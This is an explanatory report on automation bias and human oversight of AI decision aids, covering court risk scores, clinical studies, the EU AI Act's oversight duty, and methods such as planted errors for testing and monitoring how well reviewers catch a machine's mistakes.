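This matters for small shifts too. In Benk and Miller's experiment on spotting themes, people had a high threshold of 1.16 without the machine, and a plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19, to 0.97. That seems harmless when half the cases are true. But with a d′ of 1 and 100 true cases in 10,000, the same shift would uncover six or seven more true cases and add about 220 false alarms.

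A program's probabilities can also become inaccurate when it is used in a new place. Suppose developers calibrated a classifier on a set of lesions, half of them malignant, and a hospital uses it in a screening programme where 1% of lesions are malignant. The classifier gives one lesion a 70% chance of malignancy. If malignant lesions look the same in both settings, and benign ones do too, the hospital has to multiply the classifier's odds (70 to 30) by the local odds of malignancy (1 to 99) and divide by the odds in the calibration set (1 to 1), which gives a probability of about 2.3%. A dermatologist who sees "70%" on her screen cannot detect the mistake from one lesion.

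### Risk scores in American courts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the person may go home until the trial and on what terms. The judge can release the person without payment or require cash bail, which the person must pay to leave jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score that predicts whether the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. Researchers have studied these scores with real defendants in several places.

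A change in Kentucky law lets researchers separate the effect of a recommended action from the effect of the risk information. Before June 2011, a court officer phoned the judge within a day of the arrest, described the case, and could mention whether a checklist rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. The judge decided within minutes. The new law kept the same checklist but made the rating a compulsory part of the call and recommended release without money bail for anyone rated low or moderate.

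Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Release without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the high-risk group, for whom the law recommended nothing. Some of that increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored the ratings and now had to hear them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributed a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendation itself, for cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, whose low rating can hardly have given judges new information.

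The legislature set the threshold for its recommendation far from existing practice. The checklist rated 90% of defendants low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. The law applied the recommendation to scores below 14 out of a possible 24, but matching what judges already did would have meant applying it only to scores below 4.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the law professor Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of more than a million Kentucky cases, found a significant change in bail-setting but only a small increase in the number of people who left jail before trial. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The changes eroded as judges returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016.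 Albright's data end in June 2013, so her estimate probably reflects the recommendation's effect when it was strongest.

**Wisconsin and Utah.** Two randomised trials tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for age and eight items of criminal history to predict missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests. A local rule turns the scores into a recommendation. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, held hearings, while judges in Utah read files online, with no hearing or lawyers. In both trials, researchers randomly chose the cases in which judges received the PSA. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim data on 1,891 Dane County cases, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 9,855 Utah cases. The table combines figures from both papers.

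| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% |
| Judges released without cash bail, no PSA shown | 75% | 18% |
| Judges released without cash bail, PSA shown | 74% | 24% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed, no PSA shown | 30% | 58% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed, PSA shown | 25% | 52% |

Showing judges the PSA brought them about six points closer to its recommendations in both Utah and Dane County. In Utah, judges had been much harsher than the recommendations, so they released more people. In Dane County, the judge had been harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, so the changes cancelled out. A vendor who had seen only one of these trials would have wrongly predicted the result in the other court.

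It is harder to say whether the decisions got better, because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if free. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by comparing the two randomly chosen groups, which should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If a judge with the PSA releases more of those people, he must be imposing needless cash bail on correspondingly fewer. The researchers can therefore estimate how much the error rate changes, even though they cannot know the rate itself.

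In Dane County, the judge agreed with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) more often when shown its recommendations, but was not significantly better at deciding who needed cash bail. If the county had followed the PSA automatically, it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail, especially on non-white defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, also found little overall effect, though the tool may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

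In Utah, about 16.2% of people were rearrested within two years when judges did not have the PSA and 17.1% when they did, based on the published rates weighted by group size. Chance could easily produce that difference. Judges with the PSA therefore released more people without cash bail, with no clear rise in rearrests. Imai and colleagues conclude that the tool's value depends on how one weighs the harms. The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the wider the range of assumptions under which decisions made with the PSA are better.

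They also object that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, while the judge needs to know whether bail would make a difference. Bail might prevent one person with a 30% risk from committing a crime, while another with the same risk would commit it anyway once out of jail. Bail could even lead a third person to offend who otherwise wouldn't have, for example through the loss of a job. A high score alone is therefore not a reason to intervene, and a judge who overrules it may be responding to something it leaves out.

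Judges in Virginia used risk scores in sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared nonviolent offenders just either side of the cut-off for a recommendation to avoid prison or jail. Those who just qualified were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed fewer than half of all such recommendations. Sentences grew longer for people with high scores and shorter for those with low ones, so total incarceration stayed the same. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also found no detectable gain in public safety.

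Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The scores made young defendants about four points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the figure would have been 15 points. By the definitions used earlier, many of these decisions were under-reliance, because the judge rejected a recommendation based on a correct prediction of reoffending. But the judges were pursuing a different aim, so better calibration would not have changed their decisions. The disagreement calls for a discussion about aims. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025), which drew on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, similarly found that they used the scores strategically to manage competing pressures from the institutions around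 them.

These courts differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which condition caused a difference in decisions. Experiments that isolate one condition are better at identifying causes, but they take place in artificial settings.

| Condition | What a designer can change | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true cases | Recalibrate the program and reset the cut-off for each site | Displayed probabilities run well above or below local outcomes |
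| Time pressure | Cases per shift, number of prompts | Final answers move closer to the machine's on busy days |
| Feedback | Which outcomes people see, and on which cases | People's opinion of the machine stays the same when its record changes |
| Blame | Who answers for following wrong advice and for overruling right advice | People overrule less often after a publicised mistake |
| Skill | Regular cases without the machine | Accuracy without the machine falls |

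### Time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found signs that people who are short of time accept wrong advice as often as they otherwise would, but end up further from the right answer when they do. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round they had to hurry on half of the images.

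The AI improved the estimates overall and offset some of the harm done by the time limit. But in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, a pathologist who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Because the 560 include assessments in which the pathologist was wrong to begin with or the AI was right, the rate of switching among pathologists who were right and received wrong advice must be higher than 7%.

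Hurrying did not make such reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. One way to see why is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the machine's that the person travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 50% and settles on 39%, the advice has a weight of 0.45, because the pathologist moved 45% of the way toward it. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own initial estimate. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, but the expert's own estimate still counted for slightly more. More experienced experts, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied less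 on the AI.

A percentage estimate can shift a little or a lot, so the damage can show up as larger errors. Someone choosing between "biopsy" and "no biopsy" can't shift partway, so a stronger pull towards the machine's recommendation may make more people change their choice. A clinic that makes yes-or-no decisions should therefore find little reassurance in the unchanged frequency. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and another in which they relied less. Their own experiment was small, used one task, and always put the AI round second.

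In practice, the number of cases a person gets is usually what matters. In Kentucky, the judge had a few minutes on the phone. A reviewer with 200 files and eight hours has 2.4 minutes for each, not counting breaks, and probably less for the difficult ones.

### Learning from outcomes

People who see how their decisions turn out ought to discover when a machine is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with practising physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, using a task that made the machine's error easy to find in principle.

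In their first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as hardly sensitive. The classification was worthless because in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

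The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between 70 and 20. Physicians' general attitudes to AI had no detectable effect on how often they prescribed the drug.

The physicians' response to the label seems to have made it look correct. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, because more of them got the drug. A physician who counted recoveries would conclude that the label was right. To see that it was wrong, she would have to compare the treated patients in the two groups, and then the untreated ones, but she had left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happens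 without the drug. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that either.

The task included no symptoms or histories that might have raised suspicion, and real doctors also learn from colleagues and published trials. But judges have less information than these physicians did, because when they jail someone on a harsh recommendation, they cannot learn from that case that the recommendation was wrong.

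This is consistent with the earlier finding that feedback is associated with better results when people work with machines. In most of those experiments, participants learned the right answer regardless of their choice. At a clinic or a court, the outcome depends on the decision, and staff need someone to organize the results for them, for example by comparing recovery rates for treated patients under each label.

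### Blame

Albright believes that the Kentucky recommendation worked by changing who would take the blame. In her model, a judge bears a cost for jailing someone and a reputational cost if someone she released gets into trouble. She demands money bail when

P(misconduct) > P(detained) × (cost of detention / blame for misconduct)

Suppose half the people who have to pay bail cannot and stay in jail, and the judge minds the blame for a bad release five times as much as she minds a detention. She will then demand bail when the risk is above 10%. If the state recommends release, she can point to the recommendation when something goes wrong. If that halves the blame, her cut-off rises to 20%, and everyone with a risk between 10% and 20% goes home without paying, though she has learned nothing new about them. This model is the counterpart of McLaughlin and Spiess's, in which a recommendation makes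 going against the advice worse for the decision-maker.

Kentucky's judges could overrule the recommendation by saying a couple of words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone, so the effort of disagreeing can't explain much of the change. Albright's data fit the blame account better than the idea that judges learned something from the recommendation. They could also fit accounts she did not test, for instance that judges took the new law as a statement of what the legislature wanted and went along with it for a while.

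Virginia's risk tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet incarceration fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Several judges told them that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have.

A person who overrules advice can be blamed for the outcome. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. But a person who accepts wrong advice may also be blamed. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column first published in the Financial Times, cites the scholar Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who bears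 the responsibility when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The column argues that blaming the person who made the final decision may be unfair if nobody designed the system to counter automation bias, and that doing so may also delay repairs to the system.

The difference between the two kinds of blame matters most to a designer. If a crisis-line operator expects a disciplinary hearing for ignoring a flag but little blame for following a wrong one, she will follow flags she doesn't believe. A hotline can reduce the difference by deciding in advance to judge both mistakes by whether the choice was reasonable given what the operator knew at the time. It has to keep to that after a bad outcome, when doing so will be hardest.

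### Losing skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job makes the rest harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the other tasks to operators, who then get little practice, spend tiring hours watching the machine, and have to step in at rare, critical moments. Operators therefore need more training than before.

Selective automation fits this description closely. In the fact-checking task of Agarwal and colleagues, a better model left people with only about 14% of the statements. The estimate of people's accuracy on those statements came from participants who had also seen the easy ones. If people need ordinary cases to stay good at the hard ones, their accuracy will fall after launch, and the range the designer automated will no longer be the right one.

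The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight suspicious tissue. In examinations done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. This is a large drop, but the study was observational and compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload may account for part of it.

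In the running example, suppose the dermatologist's own accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.64 and everything else stays the same. Her accuracy with advice then falls from 0.754 to 0.712. The advice offsets about a third of the loss, which makes the loss easy to overlook, but she loses the full six points whenever the program is down.

Practice would sacrifice little by comparison. If she judged one lesion in ten without the machine, she would lose 5.4 points on those cases, or about half a point overall. Airline pilots similarly fly manually from time to time. Having people judge each case before they see the machine's recommendation might also preserve skill, because they would practise on every case, as long as they take their first answers seriously.

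### What a legal duty of oversight can do

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes much of this a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include programs for sorting emergency calls, many tools for courts and police, and AI in many medical devices. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the article's term for a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

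None of this applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists, which would include the crisis line's program. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and probably applies to the lesion classifier.

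The duty on automation bias concerns awareness, which helps somewhat. The general warning that Vicente and Matute tested led people to copy fewer errors, but they still copied some. Awareness does not change the other conditions in this section. A doctor who understands automation bias can still have only 2.4 minutes per file, see only the outcomes of her own decisions, and expect trouble if she overrules the machine.

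Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar case about American public agencies, where new rules often require a human reviewer. He argues that such rules may ensure a person is present without ensuring that the person exercises judgment. He reports from his own research that people who got direct answers from a system came to rely on it more and later missed even obvious errors. He recommends that agencies test whether users can still spot failures after long exposure, and check that reviewers can overrule the system in practice.

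Human review in court can be more than a formality and can improve decisions. Dane County's judge disagreed with the PSA in a quarter of cases even after seeing it, and following the tool automatically would have imposed needless cash bail on more people. A law requiring a human decision was justified there. On the fact-checking task, with a 2026 model, the same law would have lowered accuracy by about three points. If accuracy is the measure, a single rule for all high-risk uses will therefore protect people in some settings and harm them in others.

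Stevenson and Doleac argue that risk scores won't change judges' behaviour much unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommended action. That is plausible, given how quickly Kentucky's gains faded. But a penalty strong enough to make judges comply would also stop them from correcting the tool's mistakes. A legislature that wanted both compliance and an independent check would have to specify which cases require judges to follow the recommendation and which allow them to use their own judgment.

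A law can secure some of the conditions for real review by limiting the number of cases per reviewer, requiring training, and protecting people who overrule a machine in good faith. Reviewers may still miss the machine's errors, and Article 14 sets no minimum share that they have to catch.

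## Testing the arrangement before and after launch

An organisation can find out what share of the machine's errors its reviewers catch, even if no law requires it to. It can test the arrangement on cases with known answers before launch and check a sample of real decisions afterwards.

### The test before launch

1. *Name the outcome that matters and the price of each mistake.* For the clinic, the outcomes are missed cancers and needless biopsies. Suppose its doctors agree in advance that missing a cancer is as bad as 30 needless biopsies. If they wait until they have seen the results, they can pick a ratio that favours the design they already liked.
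2. *Measure the person alone, the machine alone and the arrangement on the same cases.* Comparison with the person's score shows whether the machine helps, and comparison with the machine's score shows whether the person does.
3. *Randomise the arrangement and hold the model fixed.* Benk and Miller generated GPT-4's outputs in advance and kept them the same for every group, so the model could not cause differences between designs. A clinic that changes its screens in the month when the vendor updates the model cannot tell which change mattered. It should also assign each person to one design, because habits learned on one screen can carry over to another.
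4. *Include cases where the machine is wrong.* In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft before and after seeing advice. The researchers varied whether the advice was right, how confident it sounded and whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, which let them separate the effects of confidence from those of correctness. Rare errors need a different approach. A program that is right 97% of the time makes only about six errors in 200 cases, but a test with many more errors would probably make people warier than they are at work. It is better to recruit more people and show each of them one or two errors.
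5. *Test the people who will use the system, on the task they will do.* Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. The choice of participants can affect the result. In *AI Knows Best?*, people from an online panel did better overall than experienced tutors, but the two groups did not differ significantly when neither saw an AI's suggestion. A company that had tested its tool only on the panel might have overestimated how much it would help tutors.
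6. *Continue until habits settle.* Few of the studies in the same review followed reliance over time. A team can compare u and w, the uptake of right and wrong advice, in the first and last weeks, and extend the test if they are still changing.

### Proxy tasks and stated trust

Asking people whether they understand or trust a system is easier than measuring their decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both shortcuts. The study predates today's chatbots and used a simulated AI that judged from a photograph whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal. The AI was right 75% of the time, and it explained its answer either by showing photographs of four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

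A *proxy task* replaces the real decision with an exercise that researchers hope will predict it. In one such task, 183 people saw an AI's explanation and a meal's true fat content, and guessed what the AI would decide. Most preferred the AI that showed similar meals to the one that listed ingredients (62%), and most trusted it more (58%). In a second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. Most of those who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the ingredient lists (63%) and trusted them more (65%).

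When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time with lists and 63% of the time with similar meals, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly. A team that asked users of the real system would have chosen the lists, while a team that relied on the proxy task would have chosen the similar meals, but for the wrong reason.

Watching people work can mislead too. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations. Usability testers often ask people to think aloud, so participants may check more carefully in these sessions than they would at work.

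Later evidence also makes stated trust look like a weak guide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to questions about trust were moderately related to how often they followed the AI's recommendations, rightly or wrongly, and explained about 18% of the variation. Confidence can be just as misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault.

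### From raw counts to a verdict

Suppose the clinic tests two designs, both with the judge-first order. The *plain label* shows the program's classification after the dermatologist has answered. The *second look* does the same, but also displays a prompt to re-examine the lesion if she answered "benign" and the program classified it as malignant. Twenty dermatologists use each design on 50 lesions each, for a total of 1,000 decisions per design, half of them about malignant lesions.

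The program is right on 80% of the lesions, and the dermatologists' first answers are right on 70%. These figures are invented, and the first answers are the same in both groups to keep the table small. The program and the dermatologists agree on 620 lesions and disagree on the other 380. Nobody changes an answer when they agree.

| Lesion | First answer | Program | Cases | Switched, plain label | Switched, second look |
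|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Benign | Malignant | 120 | 42 | 84 |
| Malignant | Malignant | Benign | 70 | 14 | 7 |
| Benign | Malignant | Benign | 120 | 42 | 18 |
| Benign | Benign | Malignant | 70 | 14 | 35 |

With the plain label, people switched in 84 of the 240 cases where only the program was right, an uptake rate u of 0.35, and in 28 of the 140 cases where only they were right, an uptake rate w of 0.20. For the second look, u is 102/240, or 0.43, and w is 42/140, or 0.30.

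Many researchers report the same information using two measures from Schemmer and colleagues. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. When a question has two possible answers, RAIR equals u and RSR equals 1 − w. The plain label therefore has a RAIR of 0.35 and an RSR of 0.80, and the second look has a RAIR of 0.43 and an RSR of 0.70.

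A design without a recorded first answer needs a comparison group that works without advice. If p is the share of cases that this group gets right and a is the share that advised people get right, then

u = (a − p) / (1 − p), on cases where the advice is right

w = (p − a) / p, on cases where the advice is wrong

This assumes that correct advice never makes someone abandon a correct answer and that wrong advice never leads someone to fix a wrong one. For the 2021 experiment on carbohydrate in meals, the second formula gives w as about 0.84 for people who saw the advice immediately and about 0.45 for people who used the forcing designs.

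To choose between its two designs, the clinic needs the final decisions made with each one and the weight it agreed to give a missed cancer relative to a needless biopsy. In the last row of the table, a needless biopsy counts as 1 and a missed cancer as 30, and 10% of the clinic's lesions are malignant.

| | Dermatologists alone | Program alone | Plain label | Second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
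| Cancers found, of 500 | 350 | 400 | 378 | 427 |
| Needless biopsies, of 500 benign lesions | 150 | 100 | 122 | 167 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.05 | 1.68 | 1.39 | 1.48 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Harm per 1,000 patients | 1,170 | 780 | 952 | 739 |

The clinic should launch the second look. The designs are about equally accurate, but per 1,000 patients the second look finds about 10 more cancers and causes 81 more needless biopsies. That is about eight needless biopsies for each extra cancer, and the doctors would accept 30. The *threshold shift*, which is c with the machine minus c without it, is −0.31, and a lower threshold suits this clinic because its doctors would accept many needless biopsies to find one more cancer. In a screening programme where 1% of lesions are malignant, the second look would cause about 91 needless biopsies for each extra cancer, so the plain label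 would be the better choice.

The program alone scored 780 with a cut-off that weights both kinds of mistake equally. With a lower cut-off, it would probably beat both designs, so a clinic that is free to automate should also test the program alone at that cut-off.

The verdict also depends on how precise the counts are. If all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in cancers found would run from about 5 to 15 percentage points. But each dermatologist made 50 decisions, and two or three unusually cautious people in one group could produce much of the gap. The clinic should calculate the interval by resampling dermatologists instead of individual decisions. It should also repeat the comparison with its usual mix of patients, because people may call lesions malignant more readily when half the photographs show cancer.

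Reporting u and w separately also helps a team avoid misreading an overall improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses to advice by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how detailed the advice was. Yet people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). A team that saw only the overall figure might have concluded that the explanations helped people spot errors.

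### Differences between groups of patients

A design can do well overall and still serve some patients badly. People may already treat two groups differently without the machine, so the test has to measure how much the machine changes the gap:

change in gap = (F₁ − F₂ with the machine) − (F₁ − F₂ without it)

F₁ and F₂ are the false-alarm rates for the two groups. The clinic should repeat the calculation for hit rates. If patients with dark skin make up 10% of the test, their w is estimated from only about 14 lesions per design. A measured w of 0.20 would have a margin of error of about ±0.21, so the clinic needs to include many more of their lesions than their share of its patients would suggest.

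### Measuring influence

To leave out agreement that existed before the advice appeared, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, propose an *influence index*:

influence index = α(final answers, machine) − α(first answers, machine)

α is a score for agreement that allows for chance. It is roughly the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. In the clinic's test, α is 0.24 for the first answers, 0.46 with the plain label and 0.52 with the second look, so the index is 0.22 for the plain label and 0.28 for the second look.

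Campagner and colleagues applied the index to four diagnostic tasks. Final agreement with the machine was almost the same for knee MRI scans (71%) and spine X-rays (72%), but the index was 0.00 for the scans and 0.27 for the X-rays. The radiologists reading the scans had hardly changed their minds. The X-ray figures come from seven doctors who read 12 images each, so they are rough estimates.

The index counts a move towards wrong advice the same as a move towards right advice, but two further measures separate them. The *automation bias* ratio divides how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice by how often they kept it. The *self-anchoring bias* ratio divides how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice by how often they corrected it. A ratio of 1 means that the two outcomes were equally common. (The paper's text equates an automation bias of 1 with an RSR of 0,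 but its formula gives 0.5.) On the MRI scans, automation bias was 0.02 and self-anchoring bias was 6.94, so the advice rarely misled the radiologists but also rarely helped them.

A last measure, *appropriate influence*, is harder to use:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − R) / (1 − E)

R is the share of cases in which the person responded appropriately to the advice, and E is the share expected by chance. When the person and the machine were both right from the start, the case counts toward R only if the person became more confident. Someone who was already certain cannot become more confident, so they lower the score. On the X-rays, appropriate influence was −0.22, worse than chance, even though the odds of a right decision doubled after the advice, so a clinic should not choose a design by this score alone.

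### What an acceptance rate hides

A clinic's *acceptance rate*, the share of the program's labels that people approve, reveals as little about the quality of review as the approval rate for a coding assistant's requests. Suppose two clinics both report 95%. In the first, the program is right on 950 of 1,000 lesions, and the dermatologists approve those 950 labels and reject the other 50. In the second, the program is right on 800, and tired dermatologists approve 95% of its labels without looking, including 190 wrong ones. In general,

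acceptance rate = p_M × (share of right outputs accepted) + (1 − p_M) × (share of wrong outputs accepted)

and one number cannot reveal both shares. It can only set a minimum. In the second clinic, people approved 950 labels and only 800 were right, so at least 150 of the approved labels must be wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the extreme case: an operator who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors is not reviewing its work.

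Planted errors are the most direct way to tell the two clinics apart. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming assistant, approve 97% of its permission requests. To see whether people would notice a dangerous request, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which a short test would have missed. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check. An organisation should therefore measure its own rejection rate.

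The clinic can test reviewers without putting patients at risk by planting archived photographs that have known diagnoses but wrong labels. The planted errors should resemble the program's real ones, because obvious mistakes make reviewers look better than they are. The clinic should report the rate for the whole team, because one person's results are too imprecise. A dermatologist who catches three of five planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

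Time per case is easier to collect. If a careful look at a lesion takes 20 seconds and half of all approvals take less than four seconds, dermatologists are giving at least half of their approvals without a careful look. A long time is weaker evidence that they looked carefully, because they may have left the screen open during lunch.

The clinic also needs to know how often people agree with the program when it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements, which organisations miss if they review only overrides. An expert who has not seen the program's label can reassess each sampled lesion, and the clinic can then count how often its dermatologists approved a wrong label. Each kind of decision needs its own sample, because reviewers may take more care over some than others. In *meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's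 Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs up one candidate's answers with care but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

After launch, the clinic finds out whether a lesion is malignant mainly by biopsying it, and the cancers it misses go unnoticed until they grow. With 1,000 patients, the plain label would lead to about 295 biopsies, 26% of them malignant, and the second look to about 386, 22% of them malignant. If the clinic compared only these biopsy results, it would prefer the plain label, even though that design misses 24 cancers and the second look misses 15.

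This is the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Courts face it with detained defendants, and lenders with rejected applicants. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Selective labels can damage the program as well as the evaluation. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which developers retrain a model only on the people it accepted. The data then contain only successes, and retraining pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed.

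Randomly assigning patients to designs avoids much of the problem, as it did in the Dane County trial. The design that finds more cancers per 1,000 patients should then also miss fewer.

Alternatively, the clinic can re-examine a random sample of the lesions it cleared. This is a good way to check a single design, but comparing two designs takes many re-examinations. About 3.4% of the lesions cleared with the plain label would be malignant, compared with 2.4% with the second look, so re-examining 100 lesions from each group would find about three cancers in the first and two in the second.

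Where an organisation can do neither, it can compare decision-makers who differ in how lenient they are. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) attributes this method to Lakkaraju and colleagues. If defendants are assigned to judges at random, and one judge releases 90% while another releases 60%, the lenient judge's cases show what happens to some of the people the strict judge would detain. The method cannot show what would happen to people whom every judge would detain. Judges may also notice things in the courtroom that the file leaves out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that researchers can then sometimes estimate only a range for how well an algorithm would do.

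### After launch

The clinic should leave a small random share of its patients or staff on the old arrangement. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether a change in outcomes comes from the new design or from a change in patients. The comparison should last for years if possible, since judges in Kentucky gradually returned to their old habits.

A live experiment can also show how strongly the program influences decisions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), researchers randomly varied which of two models' scores college admissions reviewers saw, and found no systematic effect on decisions. Selective labels do not affect this method because it needs no later outcomes. Its drawback is that some applicants received the less favourable of their two scores. The researchers add that reviewers who are not swayed by a score may still not be providing the oversight that policymakers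 expect.

For routine monitoring, the ICO's *Human review* recommends logging every override and the reason for it, setting error tolerances in advance, and having a manual process to fall back on. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information. For recruitment tools, the regulator expects monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

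Somebody also needs the authority to act on the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a program that evaluates job applicants. The person handling an application can ignore the program and assess the applicant independently, while staff who monitor the whole system can warn colleagues or stop the program.

The threshold for a redesign should allow for random variation. Suppose the dermatologists caught 60% of planted errors in the pilot, and the clinic plants 20 a month. If the clinic reacts whenever they catch fewer than 12, it will raise a false alarm in about 40% of months, even though their detection rate hasn't changed. If it reacts only when they catch seven or fewer, it will raise a false alarm about once in four years, and it will still have about a three in four chance of catching a real fall to 30% in the first month.

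The clinic might agree on the following triggers before launch.

| What to watch | When to act | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Seven or fewer of 20 in a month | Fewer cases per person, or a second opinion given without seeing the label |
| Disagreement between first answers and the program | Twice the rate in the pilot | Suspend the program and check its inputs |
| Overrides | Far fewer than the errors that audits find | Show people the errors they approved, then test again |
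| Gap between groups of patients | Wider than in the group without the program | Recalibrate for the affected group, or stop showing advice on those cases |
| Accuracy on cases judged without the program | Below the level before launch by more than an agreed margin | More regular practice without it |
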